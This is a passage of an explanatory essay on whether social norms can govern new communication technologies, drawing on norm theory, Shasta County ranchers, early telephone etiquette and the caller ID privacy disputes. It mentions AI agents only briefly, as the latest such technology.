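# Relying on Social Norms to Govern New Communication Technologies: The Record from Caller ID to AI Agents

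## What a social norm is, and how to tell whether one has formed

A social norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people enforce among themselves, through disapproval or retaliation, without help from the state. For example, diners tip because of a norm, although the law requires them to pay only for the meal. Norms also govern much of how people communicate, such as how late they may call, how soon they should answer a letter, and what they may repeat from a private conversation.

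Each new means of communication reopens questions about what is acceptable. The telephone did, followed by caller ID (which displays a caller's number before anyone answers), e-mail, automated calling, crawlers (programs that copy web pages), and photo-editing software. The newest case is the AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages or placing calls, towards a goal someone gave it. Governments and companies have often made no rules for a new technology and waited for people to settle these questions. Whether that is wise depends a good deal on whether a norm forms, which is hard to establish because people use the word "norm" for several different things.

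### What people do, and what they think others expect

The most exact definition comes from the philosopher Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*. On her account, a group has a social norm when its members believe that enough of the others conform (an empirical expectation) and that enough of the others think one ought to conform and may punish those who do not (a normative expectation). The members also prefer to conform, but only if they hold both beliefs. This conditional preference distinguishes a social norm from a moral rule. For example, "I did not pay my dues because I know nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse, but no one would accept the same excuse for a killing.

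A normative expectation is a belief about what other people believe, so a person's own opinion of the rule may matter little. Most members of a group can dislike a rule and still obey it because each thinks the others approve of it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A survey that asks only "Do you think this is wrong?" can therefore miss a norm that exists or find one that does not.

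Norms matter most where private and common interests conflict. Suppose two businesses use the same discussion list, and each can either hold back or flood it with advertisements. Each would most like to be the only one flooding, and would least like to hold back while the other floods. Without a norm, flooding is the better choice for each business whatever the other does, so both flood and end up worse off than if both had held back. In Bicchieri's model, a norm changes the value of these outcomes, because a business that floods while the other holds back now expects punishment.

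| Outcome for one business | Without a norm | With a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | Second-best | Best |
| It floods, the other holds back | Best | Third |
| Both flood | Third | Second-best |
| It holds back, the other floods | Worst | Worst |

With the norm in place, holding back is the better choice for anyone who expects the other to do the same, but flooding is still better for anyone who expects the other to flood. The same group can therefore end up generally following the norm or generally ignoring it, and a loss of confidence that others will comply can shift it from the first to the second.

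Theorists disagree about whether a social norm must be backed by punishment. Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, allows that some social norms go unenforced, and says that when people do enforce them, the penalties are informal, from gossip to ostracism. The definition at the head of this section is narrower because it requires disapproval or retaliation. It suits policy questions better, since a regulator who means to rely on a norm needs to know what happens to people who break it.

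### Rules that resemble norms

Several other things produce regular behaviour, and observers easily take them for norms.

| Kind of rule | What keeps it going | Example in communication |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Each person's own reasons | Checking e-mail on going online |
| Convention | The wish to coordinate | The person who picks up the telephone speaks first |
| Etiquette | Varies from rule to rule | Putting the word "long" in the subject line of a long e-mail |
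| Industry code | A trade's hold over its own members | A marketers' association tells members to stop calling people who object |
| Platform rule | The operator's power to exclude | The owner of a mailing list removes an abusive subscriber |
| Technical default | The user's inaction | A browser lets sites track visits until the user turns tracking off |
| Law | Courts and officials | The victim of a defamatory message sues the sender |

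Bicchieri's example of a habit is brushing one's teeth, which people would do whether or not they expected it of each other. A convention does depend on expectations, but only on empirical ones, which are beliefs about what others will do. If both parties to a call wait in silence or speak at once, they fail to coordinate, and that failure is enough of a penalty. People don't have to police the convention because nobody gains by breaking it.

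Etiquette includes conventions, norms and practical advice. Bicchieri classes its rules with conventions. Major, in *Norm Origin and Development in Cyberspace*, an early attempt to apply the theory of norms to the internet, counts most "netiquette" (the manners of the network) as norms, because users feel obliged to follow it even when they would prefer not to. Most of the disagreement disappears when the rules are considered one at a time. Putting asterisks around a word for emphasis is a convention. Warning readers that a message is long is a small sacrifice for someone else's benefit, so it is closer to a norm. Checking an address before sending a long message is just good advice.

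Industry codes are harder to classify. Major counts the deliberate rules of churches, unions and trade associations as norms, along with the technical standards of the bodies that design the internet's protocols. By that definition, a norm would exist as soon as a trade association published a code. It seems better to distinguish codes from norms, since an association can adopt rules that its members ignore and that the people affected have never heard of. A code may later lead to a norm, but its publication is not evidence that one has formed.

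*The Law of the Horse*, by the legal scholar Lessig (1999), is a useful guide to platform rules, defaults and laws. It sorts the constraints on behaviour into law, norms, markets and architecture. Online, architecture means code, the software and hardware that fix what a user can do. All four operate on the internet. Defamation law exposes people to lawsuits. Norms lead people to send "flames", or abusive replies, to someone who talks party politics in a knitting newsgroup. Prices limit access, and when the online service AOL replaced its hourly charge with a flat fee, busy signals limited it instead. Code can require a password. Lessig also notes that law and norms mostly punish people after they act, through the state and a scattered community respectively, whereas markets and code constrain them as they act.

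### Where norms have formed

The best-known field evidence is Ellickson's (1986) *Of Coase and Cattle*, a study of how neighbours in Shasta County, in northern California, dealt with straying livestock. Since 1945 the county's board had been able to "close" the range in particular areas, and it had done so dozens of times. Owners were strictly liable for damage by trespassing cattle in closed range, but generally owed nothing for accidental trespass on unfenced land in open range. Ellickson found that neighbours behaved the same way under both rules. Nearly all believed that owners were responsible for their animals, and few knew the details of the law. The judges, lawyers and insurance adjusters he interviewed knew even less than the ranchers about where the range was closed.

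Instead of relying on the law, the neighbours kept mental accounts of what they owed one another. They put up with small losses, and ranchers fed one another's strays for months without charge, because they expected things to even out over time. One man who lost several hundred dollars' worth of hay to a neighbour's cattle turned down replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the neighbour in his debt. Against persistent offenders, people began with gossip and other forms of self-help, then complained to county officials and requested compensation, and sued only as a last resort. Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law*, a review of *Order Without Law*, the book that grew out of this research, notes that good neighbours almost never went to court, even under severe provocation.

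Ellickson attributes the system to the neighbours' many dealings with each other. They shared water, fences and a volunteer fire department, and most expected to go on doing so. In *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, Ellickson (1989) extends this explanation to "close-knit" groups in general, whose continuing relationships give each member the power and information to discipline the others. He argues that such groups tend to develop norms that keep down their members' combined losses, both from settling disputes and from missing opportunities for gain.

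His evidence comes from whaling between about 1750 and 1870. British crews off Greenland hunted slow, docile right whales, and a whale belonged to a boat as long as a line held it. Sperm whales were more likely to break free, and American crews hunting them tended to award a whale to the ship whose harpoon had struck first, provided it kept up the chase. Each rule rewarded the hardest part of the hunt and left lost whales to whoever found them. Whaling ships sailed every ocean, but captains met at sea and shared a few small ports, so news of misconduct reached home. When the industry declined and captains had less future business to protect, American whalers went to court more often, which Ellickson calls a "scrap of evidence" for his theory.

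The hypothesis concerns only the wealth of the group's own members, so a norm that suits marketers, for example, may do nothing for the households they call.

Lessig similarly suggests that norms may be the best regulator in a small, close-knit community, with law or the market as substitutes once the ties loosen. Ties on the internet loosened in this way. Major describes how it began as a single culture of scientists and academics, whose relaxed manners became the informal tone of e-mail, and grew into a society of many different groups. She argues that norms are stronger in a small group because its members resemble each other, notice breaches and care what the others think.

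A large online population can still act quickly. The browser company Netscape once introduced a "blink" tag, page code that made text flash on and off. Users found it childish, and page authors who kept using it received critical e-mails and public ridicule. By Major's account, the fashion ended within weeks. She also writes that punishing an offender burdens the punisher but benefits everyone, so each person would rather leave the job to others. Sending a jeering e-mail takes almost no effort, which probably helped end the use of the blink tag.

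### A test with four parts

These accounts suggest four conditions for saying that a norm has formed.

1. Expectation: most of the people affected share the expectation.
2. Compliance: those tempted to breach it mostly comply.
3. Response: breaches draw a response from other people.
4. Endurance: all this lasts without enforcement by the state.

The evidence for expectation is what people believe about each other's views, and it has to cover everyone affected. If all the recipients of a certain kind of message object to it but the senders do not, the recipients have a common grievance, and a norm has not yet formed.

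Compliance is evidence of a norm only when people are tempted to break it. Most people never telephone strangers at dinner time to sell them something, but that may be because they have nothing to sell. Bicchieri makes the more general point that people usually don't see forbidden conduct, and its absence may be due to a norm or to lack of interest. An observer therefore has to look at how people behave when they would profit from breaking the norm. A few of them will break it anyway. The number of violators a norm can survive varies, and well-established norms generally have fewer.

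The response may be mild, but it has to come from people who object to the breach. Complaints that never reach the offender are weak evidence. Endurance is the hardest condition to check where a law forbids the same conduct, because good behaviour might be due to either the norm or the law. One way to address this, illustrated by Shasta County, is to compare places where the law differs, or people who do not know the law. The county's norm about cattle meets all four conditions, even though a few ranchers cared little about their neighbours' opinions.

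Everyone may endorse a rule that many people break. Major reports a rule of thumb that e-mails should be answered within 48 hours. In an office where everybody agrees with this but half the messages wait a week, staff still believe their colleagues think people should reply promptly, but they no longer believe their colleagues do so. On Bicchieri's account, they have lost half their ground for complying, and the rule fails on compliance. If nobody remarks on delay, the 48-hour rule is only a shared opinion. If late repliers regularly apologise, and those who do not apologise get a cool reception, the norm that has formed is one of apologising for delay.

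People avoiding situations where a norm would apply can also be evidence that the norm exists. Bicchieri cites an anthropologist's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and put them in debt. An observer would have seen little mutual aid among them, but the norm of returning favours explains why they worked at night.

The other hard example is a rule that people follow only because software enforces it. Suppose a mailing list rejects any message of more than a hundred lines. Every message that gets through obeys the limit, but this is no evidence of a norm, because no one could break the rule and so there were no breaches for others to respond to. Lessig compares such constraints to a brick wall, which stops people in advance, whereas law punishes them afterward. Tien's *Architectural Regulation and Social Norms* also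 discusses this contrast between code and law. To find out whether the list also has a norm, one would have to lift the limit, or watch how others respond when subscribers discover that they can split a long message into three. The list has a norm as well as a limit if the others reproach them, and only a limit if everyone starts splitting messages.

People can also respond through software. When individual readers put a tedious contributor on a "bozo filter", which hides that person's messages from them, each reader has made a judgement, and the filter is the penalty. Blocking by a gatekeeper, a party such as a mail provider that can block traffic for many people at once, is harder to interpret because it may reflect the recipients' views or only the gatekeeper's. The test requires evidence of the recipients' views.

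### Deference

Deference is a decision by a firm or regulator to make no rule and let norms form. Discussions of norms often confuse describing how people govern themselves with arguing that the law should therefore defer to their norms. *The Law and Economics of Internet Norms*, by the legal scholar Lemley (1998), separates the two. Lemley does not object to the description but doubts that the law should defer. He says advocates of deference like norms because they emerge from the bottom up, with no central author.

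Courts have deferred to norms that already existed. In the dozen or so reported English and American cases about who owned a whale, Ellickson found that judges consistently accepted the whalers' customs once a party had proved them. Those judges could examine a custom before relying on it, but a regulator who defers when a technology is new has no custom to examine and is betting that one will form. The argument for deferring this early depends on five premises, about agreement, attribution, penalty, timing and comparison with early law.

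A regulator that declines to act differs from a firm that ships a product and leaves society to adjust. The regulator refrains from using its power over other people's conduct, leaves existing law and the market in place, and can usually step in later. The firm has already acted, because its product behaves in some way by default. Lessig argues that cyberspace has no fixed nature and that the people who write its code choose its features, which build in some values and exclude others. Society therefore has to adjust within the limits of the firm's design. A company that releases an AI agent able to phone strangers has settled whether the agent announces by default that it is a machine, even if nobody at the company thought about it. The firm also profits from the product's use, while some of the people who must adjust never chose to deal with it.

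A technology's design affects whether a norm can form. Anyone who saw blinking text knew at once what was annoying and whose page it was on. Tracking by websites was harder to notice. Lessig asks readers to imagine a shop where a guard writes down their names and an employee follows them along the aisles, timing how long they look at each item. Customers would notice and could go elsewhere. An online shop could do the same without the visitor seeing anything. Browsers let users switch the tracking off, but users first had to know about it. People who didn't know they were being tracked could hardly object, let alone agree on a norm against it.

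## The argument for waiting, and telephone manners as its best case

A regulator who makes no rule for a new technology and expects people to settle among themselves how to use it relies on five premises.

1. Agreement: the people affected come to share a view of what is acceptable.
2. Attribution: they can notice a breach and trace it to whoever is responsible.
3. Penalty: those who breach the norm lose something they value.
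4. Timing: the norm takes hold before serious harm occurs or a bad practice becomes entrenched.
5. Comparison: a law made early would do worse than waiting.

Whether a norm can restrain anyone depends on whether people agree on it, can identify who broke it, and penalize those who do. Even a norm that can restrain people may arrive too late or work less well than a law would have.

The appeal of waiting is easiest to see in small matters. The law and economics article *Creating and Enforcing Norms* explains the attraction of norms by noting that a rule against bad table manners may be desirable, but would cost the state more to enforce than it is worth. McAdams and Rasmusen (2005) point out in *Norms in Law and Economics* that where people behave well without regulation, law only adds costs.

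### The case for online self-government

The legal scholars Johnson and Post (1996) argued much more boldly, in *Law And Borders*, that governments should largely leave the internet to its users. They gave four reasons why law follows territorial borders. A government has power over the people and things inside its borders, conduct mostly affects those nearby, the people governed have some say in the rules, and travellers who reach a border know that the rules are about to change. They argued that all four reasons lose their force online. A Jones' Restaurant in Rio de Janeiro and another in Oslo can share a name because they do not share customers, but a web page reaches both cities at once. If Brazil may regulate every page that Brazilians can open, every other country may do the same for its own people, and each page becomes subject to all the world's laws.

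Johnson and Post proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place with rules made by its users, and they thought this had already begun. The operator of an online system could banish a user by withdrawing a password. Users shunned or abused people who broke local conventions, and Johnson and Post saw wide agreement on the core principles of "netiquette" in mailing lists and discussion groups. Their historical model was the Law Merchant, rules that medieval traders developed for themselves because local lords, who dealt mainly with claims to land, understood little of long-distance trade. They noted that governments already defer in a similar way to churches, clubs and securities exchanges.

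This case is strong in its comparison with territorial law, which did fit the internet badly, and fair on penalties. It is weaker on tracing conduct to a person. Johnson and Post accepted that an e-mail address might not belong to any single person, and were content to let reputations attach to addresses and accounts. But someone who can open a second account loses little by being banished from the first.

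Johnson and Post also wrote that states should defer only where the online rules do not fundamentally harm "the vital interests of others who never visit this new space". This rules out deference in many cases. A user can leave a discussion group if they dislike its rules, but someone whose telephone rings at dinner never joined anything. Goldsmith (1998), in *Against Cyberanarchy*, answered the "regulation skeptics", his term for writers who doubted that states could or should regulate the internet. He argued that Johnson and Post had to show why the existing approach to law should give way, and that they had not begun to do so. The argument among the three men ran until 2002, according to Holland in *The Failure of the Rule of Law in Cyberspace*.

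### Objections to each premise

Agreement is hardest to reach when some people always send and others always receive. Lemley, replying to Johnson and Post among others, argues that people accept an inconvenient rule more readily when they expect to benefit from it soon. Peers often have that expectation, but sellers and buyers rarely do. His example is the licence that software companies put inside the box, which a buyer supposedly accepted by opening the wrapping. In a 1995 survey, about two-thirds of software licensing lawyers thought such terms would govern a dispute, although no court had yet enforced them. Lemley writes that buyers overwhelmingly believed they had bought the software. The survey did not ask buyers, so this claim rests on what they had told him. Either side could have called its own assumption the custom of the trade.

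An existing norm can also change under pressure from the stronger side. Most early users of the web assumed that anyone could link to anyone else's page, but by 1998 large sites and some lawyers were talking of a "license to link". Although no court had recognised such a right, Lemley thought that threats of lawsuits against people with little money were changing the norm anyway. A regulator waiting for a consensus might easily have mistaken the result of those threats for one.

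People have to notice a breach before they can attribute it to anyone. Tien's *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms* contrasts a closed door, which anyone can see and understand, with an encrypted e-mail, a precaution that nobody else can see the sender has taken. Breaches can be just as hard to see, as tracking by websites was. Tien adds that even people who know what their browsers disclose cannot tell whether others know, and a norm depends on that kind of common knowledge. Victims of identity theft, for example, may each think their case is isolated until newspapers and television report on the problem.

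Penalties work best on people who value their relations with the group. As Lemley puts it, "It is hard to punish a loner or a transient effectively." Stronger penalties raise the problem of who imposes them. In 1997 and 1998 a self-appointed group called on the administrators of Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, to stop relaying any message from UUNet and Netcom. It accused these two large internet providers of ignoring junk advertising sent through their systems. The threat seems to have changed Netcom's policies, but it applied to every customer, including those who had done nothing wrong, and the companies could do little except persuade the group to relent. Other private enforcers used "cancelbots", programs that deleted messages by posing as their authors. Administrators used them against advertisers, while the Church of Scientology deleted posts whose content it disliked.

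Timing is a problem because newcomers have to learn a norm before they can uphold it. Lemley notes that the internet's early ban on commercial solicitation did not survive its growth to more than a hundred million users. He admits to preferring the old rule, having been online for fifteen years. People can also get used to a design before anyone thinks to question it, and Tien observes that default settings then come to seem normal. He suggests that for many years most Americans did not think of kerbs as lacking wheelchair ramps.

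Lemley's essay cannot show that law would do better than norms because, as he says, he does not try to list law's failings or weigh them against those of norms. He does offer a third option, which is for courts to adapt old doctrines. By the late 1990s, American courts had decided hundreds of internet cases this way, and he thought they were doing "a pretty good job". A regulator who fears a hasty statute can therefore let existing law apply while norms develop.

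Tien's main worry supports waiting, at least in part. When a government builds a rule into equipment, people may never have the experience that would have produced a norm. A 1994 US law required telephone companies to make their networks easy for the police to tap. Without it, Tien argues, some companies might have sold encrypted calls, and the public would have had a chance to get used to private conversation by telephone. Courts may then treat what the equipment permits as what society expects. In 1967 the US Supreme Court protected a call from a telephone booth partly because the caller had shut the door, and Tien asks what would have happened if the government had required booths without doors. He is criticising the state, but a company that offers only one design prevents that experience just as effectively. His argument favours waiting only if the product leaves people room to behave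 differently.

### When a norm restrains someone

Many people obey a norm because they believe in it, whether or not anyone is watching. For the rest, what matters is whether breaking it pays. Let *G* be the gain from a breach, *p* the chance that others identify whoever is responsible, and *L* what that person then loses. The norm restrains them only if

*G* < *p* × *L*.

Suppose a man wants to telephone a neighbour at eleven at night with a question that could wait until morning. Asking now is worth $2 to him. The neighbour will almost certainly know who is calling, and the man would lose goodwill worth $50 in small favours. Suppose someone else sends a million unwanted advertisements, makes a tenth of a cent on each, and risks only a closed account that would cost $500 to replace. The table adds a third case, in which the man calls his neighbour without giving his name. The figures are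 illustrative.

| Who breaches the norm | Gain | Chance of being identified | Penalty | Chance × penalty | Restrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour who calls late | $2 | 90% | $50 | $45 | Yes |
| Same neighbour, calling anonymously | $2 | 2% | $50 | $1 | No |
| Anonymous sender of a million messages | $1,000 | 1% | $500 | $5 | No |

The neighbour's gain and penalty are the same in the first two cases, so anonymity alone explains why he behaves differently. Identifying the mass sender every time would not be a deterrent, because the sender would lose $500 and gain $1,000. If the chance of identification stays at 1 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $100,000, and disapproval rarely costs anyone that much.

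Scale also weakens the response. A million messages that take five seconds each waste nearly 1,400 hours in total, but no single recipient has reason to spend even ten minutes tracking down the sender. So *p* should strictly be the chance that someone both identifies the offender and acts on it.

### How the telephone acquired manners

Alexander Graham Bell introduced the telephone in 1876, and Americans had more than a million by 1900, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn’t the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills*. At first, the telephone had no settled etiquette. In *New Telecommunications Technologies And Emergent Norms*, the sociologist Marx (1994) writes that people wondered, among other things, whether they could call someone they had not been introduced to, and whether they could have a servant place the call, leaving the other person waiting on the line.

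Early telephone users were often rude. The Saturday Evening Post's *Bad Manners on the Line* (2016) reprints a 1900 article by Angus Hibbard, general manager of the Chicago Telephone Company. Hibbard describes callers who opened by demanding "Who is this?", ordered wrong numbers to get off the line and, in a few cases, put down the receiver and went to find the other person for a fist fight. He advised callers to give their name and say whom they wanted, to apologise for a wrong number, and not to have an office boy summon someone to the telephone and then keep that person waiting.

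Telephone users ignored some of the advice they got. Thomas Edison favoured "hello" as a greeting, but AT&T advised against it. Futility Closet's *Brave New World* (2023) recounts that the winner of a 1910 essay contest run by Bell asked whether anyone would rush up to a house and blurt out such a thing. The etiquette writer Annie Randall White said in 1901 that inviting someone to dinner by telephone was inexcusable except among very intimate friends. By the 1920s Emily Post, the best-known authority on etiquette, accepted both "hello" and telephoned dinner invitations.

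Chatting by telephone had a similar history. A company manager who surveyed calls in 1909 found to his displeasure that 30 per cent were "idle gossip", lasting seven and a half minutes on average. The companies eventually realised that sociable calls were good business, and a California firm advertised the telephone in 1911 as a cure for the loneliness of farmers' wives. These customs are good evidence of norms that users developed themselves, since the companies and etiquette writers at first opposed them.

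Elsewhere the companies did a lot to teach telephone manners. *Early Telephone Etiquette* describes Bell's newspaper advertisements of 1916 to 1919, which told callers to begin by saying who they were. The Chesapeake and Potomac Telephone Company, which served Washington, ran a series on how to start and finish a call, according to the Small Home Gazette (2019). Hagley, a museum and library of business history, has a guide to telephone etiquette from about 1950, one of many from that period. Hibbard had given much the same advice about names in 1900. It may have been repeated because people were slow to learn, or only because there were always new subscribers. The advertisements show what the companies wanted, but they are weak evidence of what callers did.

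Marx's evidence is closer to practice. He points out that a caller chose the moment, knew the purpose of the call and had an opening line ready, while the person who answered had none of these advantages. Callers came to reduce the imbalance with phrases such as "Is this a good time to talk?" and "I'm sorry to bother you." These take a few seconds to say and make it easy for the other person to end the call.

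Party lines, on which several households shared one wire, needed their own manners. Users were supposed to keep calls short and not listen to other people's. The Washington Examiner describes a well-behaved majority who were brief and said nothing they would mind hearing repeated, and a minority who did not care about their reputations. Marx remembers eavesdropping as one of the delights of a 1940s childhood. The rule about length was probably easier to uphold, because a neighbour who picked up the receiver could hear who was on the line, while a child listening in silence was hard to detect.

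The telephone met most of the five premises. Nearly every subscriber both made and received calls, so rules that restrained people as callers also protected them when others called. Most callers were ringing someone they knew or dealt with, who could identify them and think less of them for being rude. Ordinary rudeness did little damage, so customs could take decades to settle. Legislation was also not an obvious alternative, since it is hard to imagine a useful statute on how to greet a caller.

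Telephone companies and the law backed up manners in the worst cases. When men swore at operators, most of whom were young women, Hibbard's company recorded the abuse, investigated repeat offenders and warned them. If they persisted, it removed their telephones and refused them the use of any other whenever it recognised them. Marx notes that courts gave such disconnections some support. The sociologist Claude Fischer, quoted by Futility Closet, found that the companies also obtained laws under which profane customers could be fined or jailed. The law applied to party lines too. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, one woman received a suspended sentence after a delay on a party line held up a report of a grass fire, which destroyed a shed and a barn.

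### Three routes to a norm

Marx draws three general lessons from this history about how new expectations form.

The first is practical need. Someone has to speak first on a call, and in the United States that became the person answering, while in Japan it became the caller. Similarly, users of e-mail and chat lines could not hear each other's tone, so they invented typed smiles and winks. Marx says these symbols carry no moral weight, which makes them conventions in the sense used earlier.

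People also reason by analogy with familiar things. Telephone conversations came to be considered as private as sealed letters, although some people had argued that they were more like postcards. A bolder comparison, with a confession to a priest, did not catch on. Analogy can produce agreement quickly because the familiar thing already has a rule, but it can also prolong a dispute when two comparisons are plausible. Marx asks whether files on an office computer are like a notebook in an employee's bag or like the firm's account books. The answer largely determines whether the employer may read them.

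The third source is the set of values people already share, including politeness, honesty, trust and respect for other people's choices. Social norms proper come from this source, because acting on these values requires people to give something up.

Marx wrote when answering machines, call waiting and speaker phones were still fairly new, and much of his discussion lists unsettled questions, such as whether it was rude to hang up on a machine without leaving a message, or whether its owner could let it play a caller's private message aloud in front of guests. Some answers were taking shape. A recording that said "we can't come to the phone right now" let people screen calls without lying that nobody was home. For call waiting, which signals a second call during the first, Marx recommends saying "I'm sorry, may I take this" rather than "I have to take this." He had also noticed that when someone's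 second telephone rang, the person they were talking to often offered to let them answer it, but seemed to do so less often for the click of call waiting. He suspected that people seem more considerate when they don't propose leaving the conversation themselves, and that a ringing bell is harder to ignore.

Speakerphones are easy to govern in one respect and hard in another. Users can tell the other person that the speaker is on and ask whether they mind, but the other person usually cannot check a claim that nobody else is in the room. As with eavesdropping on a party line, a norm may exist and most people may respect it, but those who break it are unlikely to get caught.

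Marx derives fifteen principles from such cases. Several concern honesty, requiring that people be told what the technology in use can do and forbidding deceiving them or recording them without their knowledge and consent. One forbids imposing expense or inconvenience on people who are unaware of it or cannot control it, as when a caller ties up someone's fax machine or rings a mobile telephone whose owner pays for incoming calls. Two others deal with unwanted contact. Owning a telephone invites calls, but the owner need not continue an unwelcome call, and the caller must respect the owner's wish to stop.

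The principles about unwanted contact amount to an opt-out rule, under which contact is allowed until the recipient refuses it. This conflicts with the principle about costs, because even a first call that the recipient immediately ends takes some of their time. The conflict hardly matters between acquaintances, but it matters a great deal when thousands of strangers may each make a first call. Marx accepts that his principles may conflict and that the choice between them has to depend on context.

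He presents them both as predictions of what people will come to expect and as advice on what they should expect. That makes them hard to test, because a widespread breach might refute the prediction or merely show that people are ignoring the advice. His evidence is also informal, drawn from everyday observation, news stories and cartoons. He expected research to confirm that people held these assumptions, but the essay reports no survey that tests this.

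### Where manners stop

Marx writes that we cannot "wait for manners to evolve to protect us", and that the more serious violations call for legal remedies. In his account, manners govern how individuals treat each other, but not dealings between organisations and individuals. But he thinks moral appeals influence a large part of the population, especially when there is little temptation to do wrong. The restraint condition implies the same, since a small gain from doing wrong is easily outweighed.

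Automation makes it more tempting to bother people. Callers once had to dial every number themselves, which limited how many people one caller could bother. Automatic diallers, e-mail and voice mail removed that limit. Marx describes a message that an automated debt collector left on the wrong person's answering machine. It named a patient, said a doctor had treated them for an infectious disease, and demanded $89. A human caller might have realised the mistake and hung up in embarrassment, but a machine cannot be embarrassed or meaningfully apologise.

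In the meantime he advises people to protect themselves by refusing a technology, letting the telephone ring, asking marketers to take them off their lists, or asking a salesman for his home number so that they can call back at a more convenient time. Nearly all of this puts the work on the person disturbed, unlike his suggestions for designers. Some European telephones had a light that came on when anyone picked up an extension, and Marx notes that automatic diallers can check who has answered before delivering a message. The light improves attribution directly because it exposes eavesdroppers whom party-line manners could not catch.

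### Two cautions about the record

Norms that work leave little evidence. Marx observes that people generally notice manners only when someone breaches them, and that scholars have written far more about new laws than about new manners. An intrusive practice that leads to complaints, lawsuits and statutes is easy to study decades later, but hardly anyone records the calls people decided not to make because it was too late. A collection of well-known cases will therefore make norms look less successful than they are, so counting its failures cannot show how often waiting works. Comparing the cases is still useful because it can show which of the five premises held where norms succeeded and which broke down where they did not.

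The other caution is that some apparent successes of social norms owe a good deal to the law. Stanford GSB (2019) describes research by Benoît Monin, Michael Tomz and a colleague on whether firms go further than the law requires in order to reduce support for regulation. If they do, an industry may behave well only while it fears legislation, and a government that promised never to act would remove the reason for the good behaviour.

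The effects of a law can also spread by imitation. Hilary and Huang, in *Regulation through social norms*, studied American state laws on company takeovers that affected how open firms were with information. When the largest firms changed their practice, firms in the same industry that the laws did not cover changed theirs too. Someone who looked only at those other firms would have seen a norm that seemed to form without any law.

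The evidence that norms governed people's conduct is stronger if the conduct began before anyone proposed a law and continued after the threat of one had passed. By this standard, the telephone's record is mixed. People came to accept "hello" and dinner invitations by telephone without any involvement of the law, so these show what people can settle for themselves. Politeness to operators is much weaker evidence, because callers who swore at them could lose their telephones and, in some places, go to jail.

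## Caller ID: two claims to privacy

Telephone manners worked best between people who knew each other, but for about a century people had to answer the phone to find out who was calling. In 1987 New Jersey Bell began selling caller ID, which removed that need. It seemed likely to strengthen manners by making callers easier to identify. But it also revealed the numbers of people who had good reasons to hide them, and regulators, judges and telephone companies argued for nearly ten years about whether the privacy of the caller or the person called should come first.

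### How the number travels

Caller ID depends on a network called Signalling System 7, which carries information about a call on a separate channel from the conversation. As Lee explains in *U.S. Telecommunications Privacy Policy and Caller ID* (1993), the caller's local exchange sends the caller's number to the exchange that serves the person being called. If that person subscribes to caller ID, the second exchange sends the number down the ordinary telephone line during the first silence between rings. A display unit then shows the number and may store it with the date and time. In the early 1990s the unit cost $60 to $80 and the subscription $6 to $10 a month.

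The receiving exchange gets the caller's number even when the caller wants to hide it. A marker sent with the number, called a privacy indicator, stops the exchange from displaying it. Telephone companies came to offer three ways to hide a number.

| Option | What the line normally does | What the caller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Per-call blocking | Shows the number | Dial \*67 before a call to hide it |
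| Per-line blocking | Hides the number | Nothing, so every call stays hidden |
| Per-line blocking with per-call enabling | Hides the number | Dial another code, later \*82, to show it |

### Anonymity and solitude

Supporters and opponents of Caller ID both said they were defending privacy. Callers wanted to choose who learned their numbers, and recipients wanted to choose who could interrupt them. Lee's doctoral dissertation calls these interests anonymity and solitude. In a Bell Atlantic survey, 73 per cent of subscribers said they had bought the service to combat abusive calls, and 60 per cent to manage their calls in general. Supporters also expected fewer bomb threats and false fire alarms.

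The strongest objections concerned people in danger. In Pennsylvania, an administrative law judge hearing evidence for a regulator found that the service endangered battered women, the people who helped them, police officers and their informants. A woman who called home from a shelter might reveal where she was. He also found that the service could increase sales calls, because businesses could record their callers' numbers.

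Many more people paid to keep their numbers out of the directory: about 27 per cent of American customers, and 47 per cent in Nevada. The telephone companies replied that their terms of service already required callers to identify themselves. They also argued that an unlisted number protects people from receiving unwanted calls, whereas a caller has chosen to make contact. But a shop that captures an unlisted number can ring it back, which is what the customer paid to prevent.

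Joseph Baer, an engineer from New York, proposed a compromise in 1990. Under his plan, customers with unlisted numbers could register a confidential code of letters and digits, which recipients would see instead of the number. Recipients could then recognise regular callers and report abusive ones without learning their numbers. The companies answered that the technology did not exist and would take at least three years to build, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates calls between states, rejected the idea.

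The public still disagreed about caller ID three years after its introduction. In a 1990 Harris poll, 27 per cent of respondents wanted to outlaw the service, 23 per cent wanted no limits on it, and 48 per cent favoured a compromise, caller ID with blocking. The D.C. Public Service Commission, in *State Perspective Privacy Proceedings*, described "extremely vocal" comments from supporters and opponents of the proposal it approved that year.

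Callers also could not work the matter out for themselves, because the company's design had already settled a question that a norm might have answered. New Jersey did not approve general per-call blocking until 1993, after New Jersey Bell reached a deal with privacy advocates. Until then, a caller who disliked being identified could use a pay phone or not call, and the recipient would not learn why from either choice.

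### Opposite rulings on the same service

Regulators in New Jersey, Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and Tennessee approved caller ID with few or no objections. Pennsylvania's commission approved it in November 1989, but required blocking only for domestic violence agencies, their at-risk staff, law enforcement agencies, and people whom those agencies certified to be in danger. Pennsylvania's consumer advocate, civil liberties campaigners and a coalition against domestic violence challenged the decision. The state's Commonwealth Court ruled in their favour in May 1990, in *Barasch v. Public Utility Com'n* (1990).

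The state's wiretap law forbade using a device to capture the number of an incoming call, with exceptions that included the consent of the "user". Bell of Pennsylvania argued that the subscriber's consent was enough, but the judges said the caller was a user too. They also held that caller ID violated a constitutional right to privacy, following earlier Pennsylvania decisions that gave telephone numbers the same protection as conversations.

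Bell had suggested that people who wanted anonymity could use a pay phone for 25 cents, a credit card for 40 cents or an operator for $1.20. The judges thought this absurd. They held that even free blocking for everyone would not make the service lawful, because some people would not know about it and others would forget to use it in an emergency. They also noted that blocking would defeat the main purpose of caller ID, since people who made anonymous calls would block their numbers.

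Judge Pellegrini agreed about the wiretap law but not about the constitution. He observed that federal law and most states allowed recording a call with one party's consent, while Pennsylvania required the consent of all parties. In *Barasch v. Bell Telephone Co* (1992), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the result based on the wiretap law alone.

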